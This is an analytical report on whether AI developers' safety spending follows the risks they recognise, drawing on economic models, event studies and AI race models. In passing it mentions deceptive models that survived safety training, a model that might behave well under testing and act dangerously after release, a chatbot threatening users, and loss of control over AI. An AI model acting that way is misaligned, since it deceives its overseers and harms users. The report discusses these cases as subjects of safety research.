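# Whether AI Developers' Hiring and Spending on Safety Follow the Risks They Recognise

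## What it means for safety spending to follow a known risk

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, advertised for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms*, at $245,000 to $285,000 a year. The analyst would catch people trying to misuse the models for nuclear or radiological harm. A similar advert offered the same pay for work on *Chem & Explosives Harms*, and Axios, in *Help wanted*, counted 32 openings meant to keep people from using AI for purposes such as building weapons.

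Anthropic is a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies say publicly that their products could cause grave harm and that they hire and spend to prevent it. It is harder to establish whether they hire and spend because they have recognised the risk. A firm may devote more staff and money to a danger for that reason, or because it is growing and hiring in every area. Even if the staff and money go to the right place, they may come too late or be too little to matter.

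Here, a recognised risk is a hazard that a firm has itself described in public statements, filings, tests or internal records. For example, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, states in a passage dated 22 February 2026 that the company's most powerful models can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. The company also publishes Risk Reports, the first of which assesses how far its systems pose catastrophic risk in several categories. Documents like these show what the firm knew. Under this definition, however, a firm that never looks for a hazard could neglect it for years without ignoring a recognised risk. Money spent looking for hazards therefore counts as safety spending too.

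Safety investment means the staff, money or computing power (compute) that a firm uses, or the delay it accepts, to make harm less likely or less severe. Delay counts because a finished model earns nothing from customers until it is released, and compute counts because developers have other uses for all of it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides a growing stock of compute among paying customers, safety research and capability research (work meant to make models more able). Taking extra safety compute from customers reduces their service during the development period but keeps new capabilities on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays every later capability. Gan also notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability, so some spending cannot be classified cleanly as safety or capability research.

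Spending is voluntary if no regulator or law in force required it when the firm made the decision, even if fear of lawsuits or bad publicity drove that decision. Anthropic lists its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework since September 2023 for managing catastrophic risks, under *Voluntary commitments*, with a promise of safeguards "proportional to the identified risks". That promise is close to the claim under examination.

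### The kinds of safety work

Alignment is work to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Anthropic, for example, assesses its models against Claude's Constitution, a document that describes how it wants them to behave. Some of the evidence for these assessments comes from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

Safeguards address a different problem, which is that a model may do what its user asks when the user wants a weapon. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier, a program that flags conversations suggesting nuclear misuse. Anthropic runs it on Claude's traffic as part of a partnership with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Other safeguards rely on staff. The duties in Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) include reviewing flagged accounts,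 deciding what to do about them, escalating unclear or severe cases, and telling engineers where the detection software went wrong.

A developer finds out which hazards it has by testing its models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says it is watching for the point at which a model could significantly help an expert-backed team with moderate resources make chemical or biological weapons with consequences far beyond those of COVID-19. Red-teaming is a related practice in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

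Security protects the developer's own systems against theft, sabotage and manipulation. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, could run it without safeguards. Anthropic's security goals include keeping central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, so that AI can search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems, and hardening its internal systems by July 2027.

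The Roadmap also has a heading for policy, which is separate from work on the models themselves because it lowers risk only if governments act on what the company proposes. These distinctions matter when reading a budget, because a developer could hire a hundred enforcement analysts and still do nothing about a model that acts against its developers' intentions.

### Four tests

This report assesses whether investment follows a recognised risk by looking at the investment's direction, timing, size and persistence. These four criteria were developed for this report and have no standing in law or in any industry code.

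Direction is the easiest to check, by looking at whether spending rises for the risk that the firm named. A larger overall safety budget is not enough to show this, because the increase may have gone to another hazard. Hiring more safety staff is not enough either if the whole company is doubling in size. In that case the useful figure is the safety share, meaning the part of a firm's staff, research output or compute that goes to safety, provided the firm states which of these it is measuring. Moving resources between safety projects can also be mistaken for new spending. In May 2026 Anthropic delayed one security project by four and a half months to free resources for another that it judged more valuable. This redistributed safety investment without increasing it, though it may well have been the right decision.

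Judging the timing of safety spending means comparing when the firm recognised the hazard, when it began to spend, and when it first saw harm. How strict to be depends on the harm. After a first wave of AI-assisted fraud, a developer can still spend to prevent the next. Gan's model concerns a permanent loss of human control over AI, so spending that waits for the harm comes too late. Early spending also helps in that model because safety knowledge accumulates and lowers every later hazard. In Gan's baseline scenario, using more of the safety compute early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the period's services, but capability research does not slow. These percentages depend on assumed risks and are not forecasts. The argument for spending early requires only that what safety researchers learn stays useful.

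The hardest test is whether spending is large enough, because it needs a benchmark and "proportional" safeguards could mean almost any amount. This report uses a benchmark from economics, under which spending is large enough when one more dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, counting harm to anyone. Nobody can observe that point directly, so it has to be estimated with a model.

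Persistence concerns whether a developer keeps spending on safety when safety gets in the way of revenue or of keeping up with a rival. Developers also cut safety work for other reasons, as Anthropic's log of changes to its Roadmap shows. In October 2026 the company removed a red-teaming goal because it had met it early. It also reported that it had stopped routinely running a check on its training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. Neither change counts against persistence if the stated reasons are true, but for now the main evidence for them is the company's word. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is more telling, because it introduced a distinction between plans that the company expects to carry out whatever other companies do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.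 Commercial pressure therefore limits Anthropic's commitment to the recommendations before they have any budget to cut.

### A model of what a firm would choose

Suppose a firm decides how much to spend on safety in a year, and call the amount s. With no spending, the yearly chance of harm is p. The harm would cost the firm H. Spending lowers the chance from p to p·e^(−ks), where k measures how well the spending works. The firm's expected cost, counting both the spending and the harm that may still happen, is

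s + p·e^(−ks)·H

The exponential term builds in diminishing returns: the early measures remove a great deal of risk and the later ones remove less and less. The firm does best to keep spending for as long as an extra dollar saves it more than a dollar of expected loss. At any level of spending the extra dollar saves k·p·H·e^(−ks). Setting that equal to 1 and solving for s gives the best amount:

s = ln(k·p·H)/k

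This holds when k·p·H is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar spent saves no more than a dollar, so the best amount to spend is zero.

The following numbers are hypothetical, and amounts are in billions of dollars. Suppose k is 2, so the first billion removes about 86 percent of the risk, and p is 2 percent. Suppose also that H is 100 for the firm and 1,000 for society, since much of the harm would fall on outsiders whom the firm does not compensate. For the firm, k·p·H is 4, and half the natural logarithm of 4 is 0.69. For society, k·p·H is 40, and half the natural logarithm of 40 is 1.84. Now suppose the firm learns that the danger is twice as great.

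| Yearly chance of harm with no spending | Firm spends | Society would want | Gap | Chance that remains at the firm's spending | Chance that remains at society's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.69 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 4% | 1.04 | 2.19 | 1.15 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The firm responded to the news by voluntarily raising its budget by half, so it easily passes the test of direction. Yet the gap is 1.15 in both rows, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two losses (here 10), divided by k, and does not depend on p. Better knowledge of the risk therefore raises both figures by the same amount and leaves the gap unchanged. At the firm's chosen level, society faces an expected loss of 5 billion dollars a year, and the missing 1.15 billion in spending would remove 4.5 billion of it.

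With these numbers, the firm spends nothing until the yearly chance of harm passes 0.5 percent, whereas society would want spending to begin at 0.05 percent. A hazard at 0.4 percent would get nothing from the firm and 1.04 billion from a planner who counted everyone's losses. If a risk grows gradually as models improve, a firm that follows this rule exactly will start spending later than society would want.

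The size of a firm's safety budget is a poor guide to the danger that remains. If the firm's measures worked half as well (k = 1, with p back at 2 percent), its best spending would again be 0.69, but the remaining chance of harm would be 1 percent instead of 0.5. If they worked twice as well (k = 4), the firm would spend less, 0.52, and be safer. Red-teaming may already be improving in a similar way. Anthropic reports that it compared an automated system with outside testers competing for bounties to defeat its biological-weapons classifiers. Over 24 pairings of a question with a classifier, the automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. The comparison is the company's own and covers only eight questions, but it shows why lower spending on one kind of safety work need not mean neglect.

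In a similar, older model from information security, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that a firm's best spending never exceeds about 37 percent of its expected loss, for two broad classes of assumptions about how spending reduces breaches, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains. The firm's best spending in the model above is within this ceiling, at 0.69 billion, or 35 percent of its expected loss of 2 billion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the ceiling to controls on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and treats a programme that costs more than about a third of the expected harm as over-insurance. That advice is reasonable as long as the expected harm includes everyone's. Society's preferred spending of 1.84 billion is 9 percent of society's expected loss but 92 percent of the firm's, so a finance director who counted only the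 firm's own losses would reject it as waste.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even at the low probabilities, around 1 percent, that the paper attributes to Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic of such risks. That figure assumes the money buys complete safety, so it measures what safety would be worth but not how much of it spending can achieve.

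Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, addresses the question more directly. His equation has the same exponential form as the one above, but adds a portion of risk that no amount of money can remove. His baseline assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction, realised once after ten years. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. If the initial risk is halved, it falls to 8.3 percent. Across simulations that draw the parameters at random, the average exceeds 8 percent, and in most cases at least 1 percent is justified. These amounts are for a whole society, and no firm could pay them. They also depend heavily on the assumed effectiveness of spending, which Jones has no measurement of and varies from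 zero to nearly complete success. In some of his scenarios the best amount is zero, mostly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

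## The case that firms invest as risks become known

The firm in the model above raised its safety budget by half, without being ordered to, when it learned that its product was twice as dangerous. There is a good case for expecting AI developers to do the same. A developer tests an AI system before outsiders can use it, so it usually sees a new hazard first. It has reason to act, because an accident would drive away customers and staff and lower the company's value. The net cost of acting is less than the safety budget, since much safety work also improves the product. Dangerous abilities tend to emerge gradually, so developers have time to respond to the first warnings, and the staff and money they add reduce the risk.

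If all five premises hold, developers acting in their own interest will do most of what a regulator would otherwise have to make them do. But each premise can be true of one hazard and false of another, so a developer may respond well to fraud and badly to a more serious hazard.

### Seeing the hazard first

Developers often work with models more advanced than any they have released, as Delaney, Guest and Williams point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). Outside researchers usually have to wait until those models are released. By 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published policies for monitoring dangers as their models became more capable.

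However, Delaney and colleagues give two reasons why the company best placed to find a hazard may prefer not to find it. The company may be more likely to lose a negligence case if it can be shown to have known of the danger before harm occurred. A failed test can also damage its reputation, so it may design tests that look rigorous but are easy to pass.

Developers have a reason to look for faults because not knowing about a fault does not prevent the accident it causes. If customers will run into a fault within weeks, as with a chatbot that insults its users, the developer gains by finding it first. This argument is weaker for a model that helps someone build a weapon, because a user who discovers that fault has a strong reason to keep quiet. Laws also increasingly require testing, but this supports the case less well because the spending they require is not voluntary.

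### What an accident costs

Economists measure the cost of an accident to shareholders with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, predict the return for the day of the accident, and attribute the rest of the day's movement to the accident. If R is the share's return on a given day and M is the market's, this abnormal return is

R − (α + βM)

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is the share's average return apart from the market's movements. Suppose α is zero and β is 1.2. If the market falls 1 percent on the day of an explosion and the share falls 2.5 percent, the market accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the share's fall and the explosion for the other 1.3.

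Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, applied the method to 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. They found about 200 events in the English-language press and dropped two-thirds because no listed company was responsible. For each remaining accident, they estimated α and β from the period between 190 and 10 days beforehand. The companies lost an average of 1.3 percent of their market value, or $306 million, over two days.

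The losses also grew with the harm. Each death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164 million, and a toxic release with a further loss of about $1 billion (95 percent confidence interval $0.19 billion to $1.82 billion). Companies with more past accidents also lost more. This supports the optimistic view, because a penalty that rises with damage and repetition gives managers a reason to prevent both. However, the amounts do not carry over to other industries. An earlier study of 67 US airline crashes, which Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite, estimated the loss at $38,000 per death or serious injury in 1985 dollars.

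The stock market's penalty for an accident is still small. An explosion at a French agrochemical plant in 2001 killed 30 people and injured 2,500, and one at a BP refinery in Texas in 2005 killed 15. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna associate these two accidents, the most dramatic in their sample, with losses of about 3 percent of the companies' market value in the first days. A manager must also weigh the loss by its probability. If the average accident in the sample had a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year, ruling it out would save shareholders about $6 million a year on average. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna doubt that losses of this size seriously threaten managers.

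Later research has mostly strengthened that doubt. Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens (2021), in *Shareholders and the environment*, reviewed more than 100 event studies and found that share prices fell by an average of about 2 percent after environmentally harmful events, with a median fall of 0.6 percent. Cherkasova and Zakharova (2024), in *Market Reaction to Environmental Disasters*, examined 80 accidents at oil, chemical, mining and energy companies between 2000 and 2020 and concluded that investors did not actively sell these companies' shares.

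Whether the loss lasts also matters. Carpentier and Suret (2015), in *Stock market and deterrence effect*, followed share prices for up to a year after 161 accidents reported on the front page of the *New York Times* over half a century. One year after environmental accidents, the average loss was indistinguishable from zero. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna had found a more lasting effect for accidents with a toxic release, which was associated with an additional loss of 12 percent after six months. The two results are compatible, since Carpentier and Suret do not exclude huge losses after severe accidents at large firms. But a manager cannot assume that a typical accident will cause a lasting loss.

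The Brazilian mining company Vale is an extreme case. In January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed more than 250 people. According to Capelle-Blancard and colleagues, its New York shares lost 8 percent that day and 18 percent on 28 January, yet by July they had returned to their earlier range. The disaster had caused a shortage of iron ore, which raised the ore's price and Vale's turnover. Vale already knew the hazard. Three years earlier, a mudslide at a mine it co-owned had killed 19 people near the town of Mariana, and in 2017 its new chief executive gave staff the motto "Mariana never again".

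Defenders of the optimistic view can answer that AI developers differ from iron ore producers because their own customers are often at risk. Carpentier and Suret found that airlines and government interventions accounted for much of the average loss in their sample. Airline passengers can be harmed in an accident, and they can book with a competitor. Many users of AI products are in a similar position. Microsoft's reputation suffered at the launch of its chatbot Bing Chat, for example, when an alter ego called Sydney threatened users. The comparison with airlines fails when a user harms someone else with the product, because the customers may then have no complaint.

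*Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?* (2015), a study of US chemical companies, found that rivals' shares also fell when an incident killed or injured ten or more people, but rose after less serious incidents. Companies therefore have a financial reason to care about the safety of their most careless competitor if it could cause a serious accident, but they can gain from its smaller accidents without doing anything.

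Investors could also apply pressure before anything goes wrong, by marking down the shares of companies that run large risks. Makino's study of 18 accidents at Japanese chemical companies, as summarised by Cherkasova and Zakharova, found that share prices fell after the accidents but had not reflected the risk information the companies disclosed beforehand. For AI, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to test whether shares more exposed to particular types of AI risk earn different returns. It finds a difference for at least one type, but the results vary by type. Such investor pressure would push developers to address some hazards but not others.

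The evidence on staff is thinner. Delaney and colleagues expect a good safety reputation to help a company recruit the best people, which is plausible, but they don't measure this effect. The staff moves after the incidents of 2026 are a more direct test.

Even a lasting loss is limited, because shareholders cannot lose more than the whole company. Most of the damage from a chemical or biological catastrophe would be an external cost, meaning harm to others that the firm does not pay for.

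### Safety work that pays for itself

A developer that cares little about accidents may still pay for safety if the work earns money. The extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with making a system safer is sometimes called the safety tax, and commercial benefits reduce it. Suppose that each dollar of safety spending brings in b dollars of extra revenue. The net cost of the dollar is then 1 − b, and the firm's best amount in the earlier model becomes

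s = ln(k·p·H/(1 − b))/k

With the same hypothetical numbers (k = 2, p = 2 percent, H = 100 billion dollars), a firm that recovers nothing spends 0.69 billion. If it recovers half of each dollar, it spends 1.04 billion. If it recovers 90 cents, it spends 1.84 billion, which was society's preferred amount when the work had no commercial value, and the remaining chance of harm falls from 0.5 to 0.05 percent. It also starts spending sooner, once the yearly chance of harm passes 0.05 percent instead of 0.5. If the extra revenue reflects real benefits to customers, society's preferred amount rises too, so the gap between the two does not close, even though the remaining chance of harm is a tenth of what it was.

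The commercial return varies greatly between kinds of safety work, so it is useful that Delaney and colleagues sorted companies' safety papers by kind. Their review covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper counted as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They searched a preprint server for safety terms in titles, checked the results by hand, and kept 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. Before counting, they drew up eleven categories from existing research agendas and conversations with experts. They put each paper in the category that fitted best.

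| Category | Aim of the research | Papers | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on better judgements of their answers | 31 | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | No large fall |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | No large fall |
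| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities and behaviour | 9 | No large fall |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Detect and reduce attempts to gain resources or power | 3 | Some growth |
| Honest AI | Make a model report accurately what it has learned | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design | Develop alternatives to current methods that are safer from the start | 2 | Incentives stay weak |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 | Some growth |
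| Model organisms of misalignment | Build misbehaving models deliberately, to study them | 1 | Incentives stay weak |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Incentives stay weak |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the damage from a model whose goals are wrong | 0 | Some growth |

The first four categories hold 69 of the 80 papers, and most of that work has an obvious commercial use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people rate highly, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful. Robustness lets a company sell systems for tasks such as surgery and driving, where an unreliable system is useless. By contrast, research on model organisms brings in no revenue and may alarm the public or attract regulation.

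The papers fit this pattern only loosely, though. Interpretability came second even though customers barely notice it, which Delaney and colleagues suggest may reflect the values and history of Anthropic, the source of most of those papers. Only three papers were on honest AI, which would be extremely valuable commercially, but companies may keep such work private because competitors could use it. The search also missed relevant Google DeepMind research on interactions between AI systems, partly because the titles lacked the words it looked for. And a count of papers doesn't measure the staff or money behind them.

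Two years ago, the review made tentative forecasts for the following few years. Repeating the count on papers published since August 2024 would test them. A large rise in model-organism research would be evidence against the forecast and in favour of the developers, because it would mean that they were choosing this work for reasons other than commercial advantage.

The serious objection to this premise is that a developer that funds the safety work that sells will neglect any hazard whose remedy does not sell, however large its total budget. The best reply is that safety work can earn money by making a product possible to release, even if it does not improve the product. Delaney and colleagues make this point about control, the last category in the table, which does not make a model more useful but might allow a company to deploy a model that it could not otherwise trust. The return on such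 work could be enormous, but there is none unless the developer would otherwise have held the model back.

### Time to respond

Schubert (2016) argues in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* that forecasters too often expect people to sleepwalk into disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and the fear that computers would break down at the start of 2000. He thinks most of his cases could have ended in catastrophe, but people saw it coming and worked to prevent it. He attributes the bias to the fact that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and to forecasters mixing up predictions, which are what they would bet on, with warnings, which describe what will happen unless somebody acts.

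A forecaster who assumed the model firm's budget would stay the same would have wrongly expected the remaining risk to double along with the danger. The firm's extra spending kept that risk at 0.5 percent.

A frightening prediction may prove false because people believed it. Schubert adds that an optimistic one can prove false for the same reason, and he warns against treating his argument as a reason to do less. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making more conditional predictions. For instance, an estimate of the risk at today's safety budgets remains correct even if it persuades developers to raise those budgets.

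Readers of Schubert's post answered with disasters that people did not prevent, including the First World War, the sinking of the *Titanic* with too few lifeboats, and the 2008 financial crisis. Others doubted that all the averted disasters would otherwise have happened. One pointed out that only a representative sample of predictions could settle the matter, and nobody had one. Schubert replied that he was making a claim about averages, which other considerations might outweigh. His argument is therefore a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, but it does not show by how much. It also concerns people in general, and if governments did much of the preventing, the successes are weak evidence of what firms will spend voluntarily.

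Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing than immediate concerns. Conflict, free-riding or unexpected technical difficulty may also stop people from acting. His argument is strongest when these conditions are absent, as with a slow and visible hazard.

AI developers have ample public warning of harms from ordinary misuse and error. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) identifies 9,001 incidents recorded in three public databases between January 2016 and early September 2026. About two-thirds come from a monitor that groups news reports, so the total depends partly on what journalists noticed.

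A model may help someone cause a pandemic without a smaller one happening first as a warning. Schubert himself says that advanced AI may be a case where catastrophe is hard to see coming. Developers can reply that they don't have to wait for harm, because tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to warn them in advance. This is a good reply as long as the tests work, which depends partly on how hard a company looks for risks. Delaney and colleagues also mention a more speculative possibility, that a model could behave well in order to pass its tests and then act dangerously after release. Reassuring test results would then delay the company's response.

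### Whether the spending works

Some safety measures clearly do what their developers intend. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Li and others used unlearning to reduce a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity almost to chance, with little loss on standard tests of ability. In the same year, Hubinger and others trained models to be deceptive and then applied safety techniques to them, but the models generally remained deceptive. Spending on the first problem reduced risk, while spending on the second showed that existing methods were inadequate, which is useful to know but does not by itself protect anyone.

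A method that works now may stop working later. Human feedback depends on people being able to judge a model's answers, which becomes harder as the answers go beyond what those people understand. Some safety work adds to the danger it addresses. To find out what someone could do by misusing a model, testers often have to make it better at the task, and what they learn may help make other models more capable.

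The usual reply is that researchers learn from failures and that, as Gan's model assumes, their knowledge accumulates. That is a reason for someone to spend early, but it may not be in a firm's own interest to do so. Suppose the measures in the earlier model are much weaker, with k at 0.5 instead of 2, so that the first $1 billion removes only 39 percent of the risk. If there is a 2 percent chance of harm that would cost the firm $100 billion, and the spending brings no commercial return, the firm's best budget is zero. The best budget for society, which would lose $1,000 billion, is $4.6 billion.

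## The case that competition holds investment below the known risk

A firm may know exactly how dangerous its product is and have safety measures that work, yet still spend too little on them. In the spending model above, the firm underspent because most of the harm fell on other people. AI developers have two further reasons to underspend. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and the months it spends on safety may let a rival overtake it.

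### Damage beyond what a firm owns

If a firm ignores the losses it causes other people, courts could make it pay for them. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell called the limit of this remedy the "judgment proof problem". A firm cannot pay damages beyond its assets, so a harm that exceeds them costs the firm no more than one that just bankrupts it.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the firm spent $0.69 billion on safety while society wanted $1.84 billion. If courts make the firm liable for the full $1,000 billion of harm, but its assets are worth only $300 billion, its best spending rises to $1.24 billion. If researchers then discover that an accident would do twice as much damage, society's preferred amount rises to $2.19 billion while the firm's stays the same. The firm would still spend more if it learned that an accident was more likely, but not if it learned that the accident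 would be worse.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that competition can keep developers racing even at the risk of human extinction, which would kill them too. It models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and concludes that the race stops only if each developer bears the cost of ruin. Tan also derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. For the worst harms, that amount may be more than a developer could pay, even with all its assets.

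### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Two teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the higher c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

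A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If the other team wins safely, it receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it dislikes a rival's safe win as much as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, skipping precautions is almost the only way to get ahead.

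Suppose that neither team knows how capable either of them is. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than losing, so it gains ε·s·e/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(2e)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Neither team can then do better by changing its own choice, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium.

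When μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Because both teams cut safety equally, the more capable one wins, as it would have if neither had cut safety. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept full safety. Both teams know these odds and prefer the fully safe race, but they cannot stay in it because either team would gain by cutting safety a little.

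With n teams instead of two, the safety level falls to μ/(en). A team in a crowded race rarely wins, so it loses less by making its own AI more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it takes great risks when that lead is small. The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

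| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the danger is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Teams with low enmity, however, can be safer when they know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. When the importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak.

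People playing a simplified race behave in a partly similar way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round. Players who were ahead tended to choose it less, while falling behind kept players choosing it. It also concludes that a taste for risk does not fully explain this behaviour. The stakes in an experimental game are much lower than those a company faces, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

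### How the safety tax changes the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety always reduces progress by one unit. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let this loss, the safety tax, vary. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total performance, and a disaster harms every developer.

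Performance p depends on the compute that a developer devotes to it, X_p, and safety s also depends on the compute for safety, X_s:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α / p^θ

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding one. A and B measure productivity, while α and β determine how fast the returns to compute diminish. When the safety tax, θ, is above zero, a more capable system needs more safety work to remain equally safe.

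Suppose a developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, α and β are 0.5, and θ is 1.5. If the developer quadruples its compute for both performance and safety, its performance doubles, but its odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9:1 to about 6.4:1. The chance of disaster rises from 10 to almost 14 percent. To keep the risk at 10 percent, the developer would have to multiply its safety compute by eight. A safety budget can therefore quadruple and remain the same share of total compute while the product becomes more dangerous.

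Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a race between identical developers more dangerous whenever θ is greater than α/β. They also find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival may raise total risk, because the rival may cut corners to keep up. A very large subsidy works better because it puts the recipient so far ahead that it can stop worrying about speed. The researchers tested these claims by computer at many combinations of values but did not prove them, and they do not estimate θ for real developers.

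In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn obtain a similar result about the number of competitors by modelling firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

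Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on that critical number. With fewer firms, the extra resources may make AGI safer, because firms can fund safety as well as speed, but with more firms they make it less safe. Growth in a developer's safety budget is therefore less reassuring when many close competitors are growing at the same rate.

### What more safety compute could buy

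Unlike these models, Gan's allocation model includes the customers whose subscriptions pay for much of the compute. It starts with a developer that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The developer takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it keeps this split throughout, the modelled probability of losing control of AI during those months is 75 percent.

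In the model, accumulated safety knowledge, S, multiplies every later hazard by e^(−S). At the starting safety share, a year of work adds about 1.03 to S, which reduces each later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Doubling that share less than doubles this learning, because half of it would continue without any dedicated compute, for example from studying models already in use, and the other half has diminishing returns.

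If customers give up 11.5 percent of their services to free up compute for safety and the new split stays constant, safety gets 14.8 percent of compute and customers get 35.2 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57.7 percent. To lower it to the 51 percent mentioned earlier, the developer has to start with more than a third of its compute in safety and gradually return to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Early safety work takes little service away from customers because the developer still has little compute and weaker models.

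These results depend on assumed risks and an assumed starting split. The 75 percent and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40 percent, a figure based on another judgement in that example. If the starting probability is 25 percent, paying for early safety work in the same way lowers it to 14 percent.

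The developer in this model also has no aims of its own. A regulator chooses the split, can see how the developer uses its compute, and can enforce the choice. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore estimates what a developer could achieve without delaying any capability. It does not show whether a developer with rivals would choose to do so.

### What racing developers would choose

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models that choice with three developers that each decide how much compute to put into capability research. In the model, a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

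Take one more month of delay, and let V be the amount by which it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up over the period) if every developer accepts it. A rule that binds all the developers leaves their chances of winning unchanged, so delay costs them only the wait for their profits. They should accept the month if V is at least r, their monthly discount rate. A developer acting alone counts only its own share of the hazard that its research adds, and it also gives up some of its chance of winning. It accepts the month only if V is at least

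N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Gan sets the number of developers, N, at 3; the discount rate at 0.25 percent a month; κ, which measures how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, at 0.075; and π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, at one half. With these values, a racing developer accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, compared with 0.25 under the common rule, and most of the difference comes from the prize.

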